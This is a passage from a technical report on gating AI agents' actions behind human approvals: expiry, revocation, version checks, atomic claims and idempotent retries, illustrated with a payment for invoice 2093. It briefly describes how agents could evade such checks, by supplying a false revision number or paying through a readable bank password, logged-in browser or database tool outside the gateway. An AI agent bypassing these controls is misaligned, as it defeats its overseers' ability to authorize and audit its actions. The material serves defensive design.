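With a 15-minute lifetime, the payment that waited 22 minutes needs a new approval. That is acceptable if such a delay happens once a month. If the queue usually takes 22 minutes, almost every approval will expire, and the approver will get used to approving everything twice. Asking for approval when the payment is near the front of the queue would be better than extending the lifetime to half an hour.

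The fifth step follows Wu and colleagues' rule that an approval can't outlast the evidence or policy behind it. If invoice 2093 were in dollars and the bank guaranteed its exchange rate only until 10:08, the approval would also have to expire at 10:08. The same applies to any credential the gateway gives another service for the payment, because a token that works for an hour would let its holder pay long after 10:15. Errico recommends issuing each credential for a single action and making it valid for the shortest practical time.

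### Revocation before expiry

When the approver learns at 10:06 that the goods arrived broken, the approval still has nine minutes left, so the approver needs a way to revoke it. In Fatmi's design, either an operator or a change of policy can revoke a permission. Revocation blocks later attempts to use the permission but doesn't undo completed actions.

The revocation may arrive just as the gateway starts the payment. Wu and colleagues require the system to put use, revocation and expiry into a single order. If the revocation comes first, the gateway refuses the payment. If the gateway has already used the approval, the revocation has no effect and somebody has to contact the bank. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials in which revocation and use competed, and each ended in a valid final state. Their test program kept its records in memory, so the trials don't show how a database spread over several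 computers would behave.

When one gateway keeps all approvals in its own database, it can revoke an approval by changing its status there. A gateway elsewhere may have to rely on a copy of the revocation list, which can be out of date. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), a design for signed standing permissions, requires the enforcing component to refuse actions when its revocation information is older than a set limit. The system is still under construction, and Racioppi reports no measurements.

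Suppose the distant gateway receives an updated list every 30 seconds and the limit is two minutes. It receives an update at 10:05:00 and then loses its connection. The approver revokes the approval at 10:06:00. At 10:06:30 the gateway's list is 90 seconds old, so the gateway would still pay. After 10:07:00 the list is more than two minutes old, so the gateway refuses every payment until it gets a new list.

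The limit is therefore roughly the longest time that a revoked approval can keep working. A limit as long as the approval's lifetime would add little protection, and a very short one would stop all payments during any brief network fault. The sender also has to send updates when nobody has revoked anything, because otherwise a quiet period looks the same as a lost connection. Each update should include a signed creation time, and the gateway should measure the list's age from that time. If it measured from arrival, an attacker could delay an old list and pass it off as new.

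The approver's authority may also end. Errico requires systems to check that identities are current and not revoked. If `controller-04` leaves the company at 10:05, the company has to decide whether that person's unused approvals remain valid. For payments, the cautious choice is to cancel them and ask the successor for new approvals.

### Renewal needs a new decision

The gateway should not extend an expired approval by 15 minutes, even when the bank caused the delay, because the approver agreed only to a payment before 10:15. A signature over the whole contract prevents such an extension. Without one, the gateway's rules have to forbid it.

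When an approval expires in Wu and colleagues' scheme, the system has no current decision and has to make a new one, rather than treating the expiry as a refusal. Fatmi similarly requires a fresh evaluation if execution is delayed beyond the permitted window.

A policy engine can carry out such an evaluation immediately. When a person has to approve the action, the system in Fatmi's design records the approval and then evaluates the action again before starting it. *Right to History* also repeats its checks after a person approves, because permissions may have changed during the wait. Such a system has to give the recorded human approval its own expiry. Otherwise, when the system evaluates the payment again at 10:22, it would find the approval from 10:00 and allow the payment despite the approver's deadline.

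To renew the approval for invoice 2093, the gateway first checks that nobody has claimed the old one, because if someone has, the bank might already have the payment. It then creates a contract with a new nonce, expiry and decision version, and shows the payment to the approver again. To make the second decision quicker without making it automatic, the display can also show that the earlier approval expired unused and list any changes to the supplier's record since 10:00.

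### Jobs that outlast their approval

Some actions take longer to run than an approval should remain valid. Suppose an agent gets approval to convert 40,000 customer records to a new format, which takes six hours. The approval may expire after 15 minutes, but that only limits when the job can start. The approver also needs to set a maximum running time and decide what should happen if the job exceeds it.

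Stopping at an arbitrary moment could leave a record half converted, which may be worse than letting the job finish. The gateway can run the job in 40 batches of 1,000 records, each of which leaves the database in a usable state. Between batches, it checks whether the approver has revoked the approval, whether the policy has changed and how long the job has been running. Each batch takes about nine minutes, so a revocation takes effect within that time.

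These checks don't require a person each time. The company can ask a person to decide again only at a few points where the risk increases, such as the switch from test records to live ones. If nobody answers, the job should stay paused, because continuing would treat silence as approval.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a permission can remain valid after its task is complete, or can expire halfway through and force a new request that no longer explains the task's purpose. The gateway should end the permission as soon as the last batch finishes. If it has to request approval again midway, the request should show how many records the job has converted, how many remain, and what the approver originally agreed to.

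## Recording the versions an approval depends on

While the payment for invoice 2093 waits, the approver can change the decision, and the company can change its payment rules or put the supplier under review. The gateway can detect these changes only if the execution contract lists the versions of the decision, rules and records that were current at 10:00.

### Who assigns each version

| Version | Who assigns it | What a change should trigger |
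|---|---|---|
| Decision version (3, for request R-88) | The gateway, each time somebody decides on the request | The gateway refuses every earlier version |
| Policy version (12) | The system that stores the rules | A new decision under the current rules |
| State revision (supplier S-118 at 57) | The system that holds the record, at every edit | A new decision if the edit touched something the old one relied on |
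| Tool version | The tool's publisher, or the gateway by hashing the tool's definition | A rebuilt action and a new approval |
| Adapter version | The team that maintains the gateway | The same, unless tests show that the bank receives identical instructions |
| Model version | The model's provider | A new decision if the model made the old one or supplied evidence for it |

The gateway should look up all of these versions itself. If it accepted "revision 57" from the agent, the agent could supply whichever number made the comparison succeed.

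A version identifier also has to change whenever the content does. A last-edit time in whole seconds can fail to change, because two edits in the same second get the same timestamp. Wu and colleagues apply this principle to policies by having each identifier stand for exactly one text of the rules and one way of evaluating them, and by requiring a new identifier for any change in meaning.

The tool version matters because the digest covers an action's values but not what the tool does with them. Suppose a new release of `pay_invoice` reads `amount_cents` as whole euros. The action for invoice 2093 still contains `"1840000"` and its digest is still h1, but the company now pays 1.84 million euros. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a related weakness in the Model Context Protocol, where a program examines a tool's description when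 it first finds the tool and then relies on it for every later call.

An adapter is the code that turns the approved action into the message the bank's interface expects, so a faulty adapter release can do the same damage as a changed tool. (The word can also mean a small add-on that specialises a language model, which should be recorded with the model version.) The execution contract shown earlier has no fields for tools, adapters or models, and a company that updates them often should add those fields.

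Whether a new model should invalidate an approval depends on the old model's role. If the old model only proposed a payment and a person then approved that exact action, replacing the model changes nothing the person relied on. If the old model acted as the approver, the new model should be used to repeat the approval check. *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which an action fails if any component the company requires for the task has changed since the agent prepared the action. The stricter rule makes sense when the company withdrew the old model for misreading invoices, because the payments it proposed should be reviewed again.

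### When version 4 replaces version 3

When the payment worker presents version 3 at 10:08, the approval passes every check on its signature, digest, nonce and expiry. The gateway must still refuse, because version 4 replaced version 3 two minutes earlier. No field in the contract can reveal this, since the approver signed it before version 4 existed. The gateway has to check its own store:

1. It reads the request number and decision version from the contract: R-88, version 3.
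2. It looks up the current version for R-88, which is 4.
3. It refuses the payment because the two numbers differ.

The rule also applies if version 4 is another approval. Suppose the supplier offers a discount for the broken goods, and at 10:06 the approver agrees to pay 16,000 euros. Both approvals are genuine, and each has its own unused nonce. Without the version check, the gateway could make both payments, sending the supplier 34,400 euros in total.

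A new decision can either add to earlier decisions or replace them. *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* (2026) makes this distinction for updates to the documents and data that agents produce as they work. If a transfer needs two approvers, the second approval has to be added to the first, but a refusal has to replace the earlier approval so that it no longer counts. The software that records a decision therefore has to state which earlier decision, if any, the new one replaces.

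Two managers may also decide at the same moment, one refusing invoice 2093 while the other, looking at the same version, approves it again. If the store accepts both decisions as version 4, the later write erases the earlier one. The store should accept a decision only if the version it replaces is still current. If the refusal is saved first, the manager trying to approve gets an error, sees the refusal and can issue version 5. No later decision makes version 3 usable again.

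### The inputs behind a decision

The decision version catches a change of mind. It doesn't catch a change in the facts that nobody has yet reacted to. Bhadane and colleagues handle this by storing everything a decision read, which they call the decision read set. Each entry identifies a fact or rule, its value at the time and its version. For invoice 2093 the set might look like this (the new values are invented):

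| Input | Value at 10:00 | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's status | active | S-118, revision 57 |
| Supplier's bank account | ACCT-7731 | S-118, revision 57 |
| Delivery note | received | delivery record, revision 4 |
| Amount that needs a person's approval | 5,000 euros | policy version 12 |
| Approver's spending limit | 25,000 euros | staff directory, revision 310 |

The last two entries are easy to forget because they rarely change. Bhadane and colleagues include thresholds, the approver's authority, earlier decisions, deadlines and the dates when rules take effect.

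If any recorded input changes before the payment is made, the approval is no longer valid and the system decides again. The new decision may be the same. Changing a detail that wasn't recorded, such as the supplier's phone number, leaves the approval valid.

Software can log every value a policy engine reads, but not everything a human approver considered, so the gateway should treat everything it showed the approver as an input. On invoice 2093, that includes the line "Earlier payments to ACCT-7731: 14", which comes from the payments database, not the supplier's record.

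### Revisions 57, 58 and 59

Restoring an old value doesn't restore the approval. Suppose the supplier's record changes twice while the payment waits:

| Time | Revision of S-118 | Supplier's status | Approval from 10:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 57 | active | valid |
| 10:03 | 58 | under fraud review | invalid |
| 10:05 | 59 | active | still invalid |

The payment reaches execution at 10:07. A gateway that compares only the values finds "active" both times and pays. Programmers call this the ABA problem, because a value that goes from A to B and back to A looks as if it never changed. Under Bhadane and colleagues' rule, the gateway refuses the payment because the log contains revision 58, which no later change can remove.

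The refusal can be annoying, since a clerk may just have clicked the wrong box and corrected it. But the approver agreed at 10:00 without knowing that anyone suspected the supplier, and might want to ask why the review lasted only two minutes. The new request can show both revisions, so the second decision needn't take long.

Comparing 57 with 59 isn't enough to apply the rule, because both edits might have concerned the phone number. The gateway has to examine every revision in between. If I is the set of recorded inputs and F(r) is the set of fields that revision r changed, the approval is invalid when

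F(r) ∩ I ≠ ∅ for some r with 57 < r ≤ current revision

The gateway should refuse the action if any later edit changed a recorded input. If the system that holds the record doesn't keep a history of edits, the gateway can't determine whether an edit changed a phone number or a fraud review, so it should refuse whenever the current revision differs from the recorded one.

In *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead record the conditions that justify an action, such as "the supplier is not under review", and check just before execution whether those conditions hold. A check at 10:07 would find the condition true and let the payment go. This suits a policy engine, which would reach the same answer if it decided again. When a person gives the approval, Bhadane and colleagues' rule is safer for signs of trouble, such as a fraud review or a change of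 bank details. Conditions work better for quantities that change constantly. If the company's bank balance falls from 90,000 to 85,000 euros, it still covers invoice 2093, so the approver has nothing to reconsider.

### Refusing after any change, or only after a relevant one

The simplest gateway stores one revision number for each record, or even for the whole database, and refuses the action if that number has changed. This catches every change to the covered data, but most of the refusals may be unnecessary. A gateway that checks only the recorded inputs avoids those refusals, but it could miss a change to an important input that nobody recorded.

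Lyu and colleagues, at Huawei, illustrate the difference with an agent that proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100. Each of the following changes gives some record a new version:

| Change while the refund waits | Response |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Update the name and keep the refund |
| The limit falls to £90 | Keep the refund |
| Someone corrects the record to show the item wasn't defective | Reconsider the task |
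| The limit falls to £50 | Block the refund |
| Another worker issues the refund | Block the refund |

The paper reports 210,000 runs testing 15 changes of this kind in three workflows. The change was harmless in 84,000 runs and made the action invalid in the other 126,000. A gateway that started over after any change did so in all 84,000 harmless runs, while the paper's method did so in none. Neither let through any invalid actions, whereas a gateway without checks let through all 126,000.

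The large totals add little evidence, because the program is deterministic and there were only 15 distinct cases. The developers also wrote the conditions and the expected answers. The test shows that the software follows its rules, but it doesn't measure how often changes in a real company are harmless.

Bhadane and colleagues made a similar comparison in October 2026, using 42 cases they wrote themselves and no live agent. One version treated every change as relevant, and the other used recorded inputs. Both found all 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. In five further cases, each with 10 to 20 irrelevant events and no outdated approval, the first version made 74 new decisions and wrongly cancelled five approvals, while the second did neither.

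Checking recorded inputs doesn't remove every needless refusal. In one of the 42 cases, an amount changed but stayed within the same person's authority. The amount was a recorded input, so the system held the action, even though a new decision would have allowed it.

The main comparison in the same test was with a system that decides once and never checks again. That system carried out 15 of the 23 actions that should have been stopped. The system with recorded inputs carried out one, which it had sent before the facts changed, but it referred 14 of 43 requests to people instead of 5. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that a gateway that only reapplied its policy before acting could catch many of the same changes, and they didn't test one.

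Both experiments assume that the list of inputs is complete, which is the hard part in practice. Suppose the gateway records only revision 57 of the supplier's record. At 10:04 the company discovers that 12 of the 14 earlier payments to ACCT-7731 were fraudulent and marks them as disputed in the payments database. The supplier's record is still at revision 57, so the gateway pays. Bhadane and colleagues warn about values derived from other data, like this payment history, as well as facts from earlier steps of a job and conditions that determine which policy applies. If the inputs are uncertain, they recommend adding more inputs to the list or sending the action to a person.

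Lyu and colleagues suggest linking a decision to every input the agent received, whether or not it appears to matter. This guards against a missing link, but the software can still miss a problem if a condition was never written down. For example, if nobody recorded that disputed payments should stop a new payment, the software will read the changed record and find nothing wrong.

The two kinds of error have very different costs. With the earlier figure of 5 euros for asking again, a missed input that loses the whole 18,400 euros costs as much as

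18,400 / 5 = 3,680

needless requests. Even if 5 euros is too low a figure, this suggests starting with the strict rule and relaxing it where refusals pile up. The safest way to relax it is to list the fields that don't matter, such as phone numbers and display names. When somebody later adds a field to the record, it then counts as relevant until the company decides otherwise. With a list of fields that do matter, the gateway would ignore the new one.

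Speed is a weak reason to choose either approach. With 4,093 recorded inputs, Lyu and colleagues' selective check took 9 microseconds, and checking every input took 2,596 microseconds, which is still under 3 milliseconds. Neither time includes fetching current values from other systems.

### The same check in HTTP, Terraform and GitHub

Widely used software already rejects work based on outdated versions, but its designers differ on which changes count as relevant.

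HTTP lets a server label each version of a resource with an entity tag. A program that read supplier S-118 when its tag was "57" can send its edit with the header `If-Match: "57"`. Under RFC 9110, the HTTP standard of June 2022, the server must not make the edit if the record's current tag is different, and it normally returns error 412, "Precondition Failed". This prevents one person from unknowingly overwriting another's work.

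An entity tag changes when its resource changes, but not when something else does, so a new payment policy leaves the supplier's tag at "57". The standard lets servers choose how to produce tags. If the server numbers its revisions, the tag after the fraud review is "59" and the edit fails. If it hashes the content, and revision 59 has the same content as revision 57, the tags match and the edit succeeds. A company that relies on entity tags to detect a restored value should therefore use revision numbers as tags.

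Terraform, a program for managing cloud servers and networks, separates planning from execution, much as a system for approving agents' actions does. An engineer saves a plan of the proposed changes, a colleague reviews it, and Terraform later applies exactly that plan. Terraform records the infrastructure it manages in a state file with a serial number. If the state has changed since the engineer made the plan, Terraform rejects the plan as stale, even if the change concerned an unrelated server. It also refuses to apply a plan that a different version of Terraform created.

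The serial number covers only what Terraform has recorded. If somebody deletes a server through the cloud provider's website, the state file stays the same and this check still passes. A gateway has the same weakness if employees can edit supplier records through a program that doesn't raise the revision number.

GitHub, where programmers review each other's code, offers a more selective rule. A project can choose to dismiss an approval only when new commits change the diff, the set of changed lines that the reviewer approved. But if the approved lines call a function and a colleague then changes that function in the main version of the program, the combined program may break even though the diff stays the same. Projects can reduce this risk with a separate setting that requires the proposed change to pass its tests with the latest main version included before anyone merges it.

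### Rejecting outdated work and running it again

Salas borrows a method from databases, called optimistic concurrency control, to decide what happens to a task after a refusal. The method lets many programs work at once without locking anything. When a program tries to save its result, the database checks whether anything the program read has changed. If so, the program starts again.

Salas, an independent researcher, applies this to agents that may work for hours before they ask to act. Each request lists the rules and facts it depends on and the versions of the model, adapter, prompts, tools and checking software behind it. A central service compares the list with the current state. If a relevant item has changed, the service returns an error with the reason, and the agent then goes through four steps:

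1. It discards the outdated attempt and any unfinished work based on it.
2. It loads the current rules, facts and components that the task needs.
3. It starts again from the last point the service has confirmed.
4. It submits a new attempt under a new number, but keeps the identifier of the intended effect.

The fourth step prevents a second payment. If an earlier attempt to pay invoice 2093 went through but the confirmation was lost, the service detects that payment and returns the original result.

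A request can fail the current checks without being outdated. If every listed version is current but the delivery note is missing, the service sends the request back for correction or passes it to a person. If the service is unavailable, agents must wait and may not decide locally from old copies of the rules.

When a person has approved the action, the new attempt also needs a new approval. The agent may well propose the same payment, with the same digest h1, but the approver still has to see it because the old approval was based on facts that have changed.

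Repeating work can take hours, so Salas suggests intermediate checkpoints and early notice of changes. These keep an agent from finishing a job that has already become pointless. The agent may keep an unaffected part of the old work only if the service approves it under the current rules.

In one of Salas's tests, a fictional company replaced its tax standard after an agent had finished the tax check on a new supplier. In all three runs, the system repeated the tax check and kept the legal check. In another test, Salas withdrew a specialised model from eight tasks. The system rejected the model's work on those tasks and completed each one once with a replacement, while eight unaffected tasks kept using the model. Salas wrote the scenarios and ran the second test on one computer with recorded model outputs, so these are demonstrations of the mechanism. Salas acknowledges that the service can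 compare only known dependencies.

### Required responses in EBL-Core

Wu and colleagues' specification, EBL-Core, sets out in a table how a gateway must respond to each kind of change. Applied to invoice 2093, its entries on changed content are:

| What changes | Example | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| The action | The amount becomes 81,400.00 euros | Reject the approval and decide on the new action |
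| The evidence | Somebody replaces the delivery note | Reject the approval or decide again |
| The policy | Version 12 becomes version 13 | Reject the approval |
| The evidence the policy requires | The company drops the need for a delivery note | Reject the approval |
| The circumstances | The supplier goes under review | Refuse if the recorded version or a condition no longer holds |
| The recorded reasoning | Somebody edits a step in the record of why the policy allowed the payment | Reject, unless the edited record passes verification on its own |
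| The contract's use | The agent attaches it to invoice 2101 | Reject the mismatch |

Approvals given under version 12 of the policy fail under version 13, even if the company can prove that version 13 allows nothing that version 12 would have forbidden. A stricter policy may forbid the payment that the old one allowed. As with an expired approval, the failure doesn't count as a refusal of the payment, and the gateway has to decide again under version 13.

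This makes a policy update disruptive. If 60 payments are waiting when version 13 takes effect, all 60 need a new decision. A policy engine can quickly redo the automatic decisions, but people have to review the other payments again. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system that runs stored test cases through a proposed policy and lists the ones the policy would newly allow, send for review or deny. A company could test its waiting payments the same way and schedule the update for a quiet hour.

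Old policies have to remain available. The same system applies the March rules when an auditor asks why the company paid an invoice in March, and the current rules to new requests. If a gateway kept only the latest version, a correct old payment could look like a violation.

The version that applies to a case isn't always obvious. Suppose version 12 covers invoices received before 1 October and version 13 covers orders placed after that date. An order placed in September whose invoice arrives in October falls under neither. Bhadane and colleagues require the system to pause such a case until somebody decides which rules apply.

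### Earlier defences against outdated checks

Security researchers call the general problem "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. A program checks something, the thing changes, and the program acts on the old result. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, published the first study of it in language-model agents, in August 2025. They took 66 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark and judged by hand that 56 were open to the problem, because one step read something and a later step assumed it hadn't changed. They called the result TOCTOU-Bench and tried three defences on it:

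- Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor stopped risky pairs of tool calls, which the language model GPT-4o had identified from the tools' descriptions. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those the agent planned itself.
- Merging two tool calls into one operation cut the time between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds on the benchmark's chat tasks.

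Together, the defences reduced the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why the starting figure is so much lower than 55 plans out of 66, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

None of these defences compares the state at the time of the check with the state at the time of use. They make risky sequences rarer and the gap shorter, but a change within the remaining 0.07 seconds still goes unnoticed. Software also cannot merge two steps when a person has to approve the second. A version check works with a gap of any length because it detects the change itself. It still leaves a brief interval between the check and the action, which the gateway has to close separately.

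Later work has moved towards checks at execution. Rashidi's July 2026 survey of 39 papers on how agents run their actions lists only two on this problem, TOCTOU-Bench and *Atomicity for Agents* (2026). The second, a study of agents that use web browsers, proposes a check immediately before each click. Lyu and colleagues' paper followed in September, but they used their own test cases, so their results can't be compared with the 8%.

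Web pages seldom have version numbers, so the browser study's validator looks for changes in the page's elements, text and layout since the agent made its plan. If it finds a relevant change, it pauses and alerts the user. Such a validator has to distinguish a changed price from a rotating advertisement, and the website provides no record of which parts of the page the agent relied on.

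## Checking and using up the approval when the action runs

At 10:03 the payment for invoice 2093 reaches the front of the queue. The approver has signed the execution contract, the gateway has the stored action, and the approval is valid for another 12 minutes. Before sending the payment, the gateway must check the contract and then claim the approval, an indivisible step that marks it as used.

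### The execution procedure

```
execute(approval_id, resent_action):
    load the contract, signature and stored action, once

    # Facts that stay the same
    refuse unless the approver's key signed digest(contract)
    refuse unless digest(stored_action) == contract.action_digest
    refuse if resent_action is present and its digest differs
    refuse unless contract.executor == own configured name

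    # Facts that can change: check and claim together
    begin transaction
        lock the approval and the records it relies on
        refuse if now >= contract.expiry
        refuse if a decision, policy or state version is out of date
        set status to "claimed" where status is "approved"
        refuse unless exactly one row changed
        save the command to send, with its payment key
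    commit

    result = send(stored_action, payment_key)
    save the result: "done", "failed" or "unknown"
```

The gateway can make the first four checks in any order, because a signature or digest that was correct at 10:00 is still correct at 10:03. Expiry, versions and status can change at any moment. If the gateway looked up the decision version and claimed the approval a second later, the approver could refuse the payment during that second. These checks therefore belong in the same database transaction as the claim. (A transaction is a group of reads and writes that takes effect completely or not at all.)

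The claim comes after all the checks so that an attempt that fails a check doesn't use up the approval. Otherwise, the approver would have to start again if the agent sent one wrong amount.

The gateway runs the stored action even if the agent resends its arguments. If their digest differs from the approved one, Kodathala and colleagues' gateway returns an `effect_mismatch` error and runs nothing.

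Running the gateway's stored copy is safer than running the resent arguments, even when the digests match, because a flaw in the canonical form can let different arguments produce the same digest. Suppose a bug drops the payment speed before hashing. An agent could then resend the payment with `"speed":"instant"` and the digest would still match. A gateway that runs its stored copy makes the standard payment the approver saw. The gateway also has to load that copy only once, because a second read could fetch something different, as in the Lobster test described earlier.

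### Two attempts to pay invoice 2093

Suppose a network fault makes the queue deliver the payment twice, and two payment workers pick it up at the same moment. If each worker first reads the status and then writes it, this can happen:

| Time | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| 10:03:00.000 | reads "approved" | |
| 10:03:00.002 | | reads "approved" |
| 10:03:00.004 | writes "claimed" | |
| 10:03:00.006 | | writes "claimed" |
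| 10:03:00.010 | pays 18,400 euros | pays 18,400 euros |

The supplier receives 36,800 euros, although each worker read the status correctly. The remedy is to make the status a condition of the write:

```sql
UPDATE approvals
SET    status = 'claimed'
WHERE  id = 'A-2093' AND status = 'approved';
```

A database lets only one transaction at a time change a given row. If worker A updates the row first, worker B's update waits. In a typical setup, once A's transaction commits, the database tests B's condition again, finds the row already marked "claimed" and changes nothing. It reports one changed row to A and none to B, so only A pays. The workers have to check that count, because an update that changes no rows isn't an error, and a program that ignored the count would still pay twice.

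This step is still necessary when the contract includes a nonce. Wu and colleagues point out that two programs can both accept the same nonce if they don't share one authoritative record of its use. Both workers therefore have to claim the approval in the same database, not in a copy that lags by even a few milliseconds. The lack of a single authoritative record is also why restoring an older copy of a saved run made its approval usable again in the runtimes described earlier.

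In a formal analysis using Tamarin, Kodathala and colleagues proved that ASU runs at most one action for each approval identifier, without assuming anything about what the approver reads or who registered the passkey. When they removed the claim from the model, this was the only tested property that failed.

### A check made too early in TYPO3

The conditional update stops a second payment, but it doesn't show that the claimed row still holds the request the approver saw. TYPO3's ADR-132, dated 9 August 2026, describes how agent software for that system got this wrong.

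The software keeps each agent run in one database row. When the agent requests a tool that needs approval, the run pauses on that turn (one round of tool calls) and its status becomes "waiting". After an approval, the agent continues and may later pause on a different turn, still using the same row.

Suppose Anna and Ben both approve a turn that changes a page title. The software compares each decision with the row, and both match. Anna's request claims the row, the title changes, and the agent continues until it pauses on a turn that deletes a page. The status is now "waiting" again, so if Ben's request was delayed between its check and its claim, the claim succeeds, and his approval of the title change runs the deletion. This is another form of the ABA problem, since the status has gone from waiting to running and back.

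The second interface, the Tool Playground, made no comparison. Its approval requests contained only the run's identifier and a yes or no, so they could approve a turn that the playground had never displayed. The playground has no approval screen yet, but its resume endpoint accepted these requests.

The developers fixed both problems by moving the comparison into the component that both interfaces use. Each decision must now include the digest of the turn it refers to. The component claims the row, reloads it and compares the digests, treating a missing digest like a wrong one. A gateway could get the same protection by adding the digest to the conditions of the update that claims the row.

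The only check the software still makes before the claim is whether the row is readable. If it isn't, the software leaves the row alone so that somebody can repair it. After the claim, the software has to test the row again, because another request may have changed it in the meantime.

If the digest is wrong, or the software can't save the approval of a turn that writes something, the run goes back to "waiting" for a new review. A tool with an unknown name counts as one that writes. Read-only turns can continue when saving fails. Refusals can too, because blocking a refusal would leave the dangerous turn open for approval. Returning the run to "waiting" is safe because no tool has run yet. A payment gateway can release a claim in the same way, but only if it can confirm that it hasn't sent the payment.

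### Closing the gap between the check and the payment

The claim and the payment still happen in different systems. The gateway's transaction might commit at 10:03:00.0 and the bank might act on the payment at 10:03:00.4. If the company puts the supplier under fraud review in between, the payment goes out anyway.

An unrelated change is very unlikely to happen in this gap. If the supplier's record changes at random every 30 days on average, as assumed earlier, the probability of a change within 0.4 seconds is about 1 in 6.5 million. But an attacker who can edit the record may be able to time the edit, and a slow bank or a queue makes the gap longer. Wu and colleagues therefore require the check, the claim and the effect to behave as though they happened at a single instant. A system doesn't conform to their specification if something relevant can change between them. There are three main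 ways to meet this requirement or come close to it.

If the approval, the records behind it and the data to be changed are all in one database, the gateway can check and claim the approval and make the change in a single transaction. This would work for raising a customer's credit limit. The gateway has to lock the records it relies on, because in many databases reading a record doesn't stop another program from changing it before the transaction commits.

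The gateway can use a **conditional write**, sending the expected revision with the request, as with the `If-Match` header described earlier, so that the receiving system compares and writes in one step. This protects only against changes the receiving system can detect. For example, a bank cannot check decision version 3 or revision 57 of the company's supplier record.

With a **reservation**, the gateway asks the receiving system to set something aside, such as a hotel room or 18,400 euros on an account. It then checks the versions once more and confirms the reservation. Nobody else can take the room or the money in the meantime, but the company's own records can still change between the final check and the confirmation. The company can prevent this by also locking the supplier's record, so that edits wait until the bank replies. The lock needs a short time limit, because otherwise an unresponsive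 bank could stop the company from recording a fraud review.

Zhang and colleagues sort receiving systems by how much control they give the gateway:

| Type | What the receiving system allows | What the gateway can do |
|---|---|---|
| Promotable | The gateway can prepare a change, inspect it and then make it permanent | Discard a wrong change before it takes effect |
| Mediated | No preparation, but only the gateway can send requests, and repeating one has no further effect | Build the request from the approved action, send it and read back the result |
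| Opaque | Neither preparation nor full control by the gateway | Limit what it sends and look for evidence afterwards |

Databases are usually promotable, as are services with a draft and a publish step. With the other two types, the gateway detects a wrong result only after it has happened. It can record the problem and stop later work, but it can't undo the effect.

If the receiving system offers no transaction, conditional write or reservation, the gateway can still keep the gap short by running its checks immediately before sending, with no queue in between. Salas accepts a small remaining gap. Once the central service has admitted an action, a later policy change doesn't invalidate it, and cancelling it requires a separate decision. Even if the agent has worked for hours, the gap lasts only from admission to effect, and Salas says a company should limit and monitor it. For invoice 2093,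 the approver could also choose a payment type that the bank can recall for a few hours.

### Crashes and lost replies

The gateway's computer may crash between the claim and the payment, so the order of these two steps matters:

| Order | State after a crash in between | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, then pay | The approval is used, but the supplier has no money | The payment is late until somebody investigates |
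| Pay, then claim | The supplier has the money, but the approval is still unused | The gateway restarts and pays again |

A late payment usually costs less than a duplicate, so the gateway should claim the approval before sending the payment. Zhang and colleagues' system also claims first, and an approval stays used if the program crashes afterwards. The order matters less when repeating an action has no further effect. For example, the gateway can keep trying to cancel a stolen access key until it succeeds.

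After a crash, the gateway may find an approval with the status "claimed" and no result. The crash could have happened before the gateway sent the payment or after the bank made it. The same uncertainty arises without a crash if the bank pays but its reply gets lost.

An idempotency key lets the gateway try again safely. It is a label the gateway sends with the payment, such as `pay-R-88`. The bank stores the key together with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the stored result instead of paying again. Several details determine whether this works:

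- The key has to identify the intended payment, not the attempt to send it. If the gateway makes up a new key for each attempt, the bank treats each one as a new payment.
- The bank has to save the key and make the payment in one step, or a crash on its side could separate them.
- The bank should reject a request that has a known key but a different amount.
- The gateway has to stop retrying before the bank deletes the key. If the bank keeps keys for 24 hours, a retry the next day could pay the invoice again.

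Retries can also conflict with the approval's expiry. Suppose the gateway sends the payment at 10:03, gets no reply, and tries again with the same key at 10:20, after the approval has expired. The retry is harmless if the first request arrived, but otherwise the bank makes the payment after the deadline. Once the approval has expired or the approver has revoked it, the gateway should therefore check with the bank about the earlier request instead of sending it again.

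The gateway must save the key before it sends anything, so the procedure writes the command to the database in the same transaction as the claim. Programmers call the list of saved commands an outbox. A separate program reads the outbox and sends each command, and if that program crashes, a replacement continues from the list.

Salas tested this arrangement with several programs on one computer. Each version of the test included one lost reply, and the retry caused no second effect. After a restart, a replacement program sent the last waiting command. Salas notes that many outside systems don't handle repeated requests this way by themselves, so the company's adapter has to prevent repeated effects or somebody has to compare the records.

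If a bank doesn't accept keys, the gateway can put the request number in the payment reference and search for it in the bank's records. A match shows that the payment was made, but a missing record is inconclusive for a while because the bank may still be processing the request.

### Why an unknown result has to stop later work

Until the gateway has an answer, the result is "unknown", and nothing that depends on the payment should start, though work on other invoices can continue. A program that treats "unknown" as failed may ask for a second payment, and one that treats it as done may close the purchase order and tell the supplier that the money is on its way.

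Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of handling a lost reply, running each one 20 times against a local test service. Two simple designs resent the request without checking and caused a duplicate effect in every run. The others stopped until they could find out what had happened.

The decision to stop has to survive a restart, so the gateway has to save it where every later program will look for it. A missing result should count as unknown. The researchers tested this with 18 tasks from a public benchmark, running each task five times. They stopped the program after it had saved the correct business data but before it had saved the record of success. In all 90 runs, new programs found no record and held back the next step. These delays were unnecessary because the data was correct, but the new programs had no saved result to rely on, and nothing in the test reconstructed the missing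 record automatically. A company that uses such a system needs a person or another program to resolve these cases.

If the payment turns out to be wrong, the gateway shouldn't automatically reverse it. A refund request is a new action with its own amount and recipient, so it needs its own approval. Salas adds that the current rules may forbid the reversal.

### Covering every route to the effect

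None of these checks helps if the agent can pay without the gateway. It might do so through the readable bank password mentioned earlier, a browser already logged in to the bank's website, a scheduled job that pays everything marked "ready", or a general database tool that can change the payment table. The TYPO3 playground was such a route inside the approval software.

Salas measured how such a route affects the company's records. When every action had to pass through the central service, the service recorded 18 commands and the outside system recorded 18 effects. When some programs also had their own credentials, the outside system recorded 26 effects, but the service still recorded only 18 commands. The service's records were consistent with each other, so nobody could have found the eight extra effects by examining those records alone.

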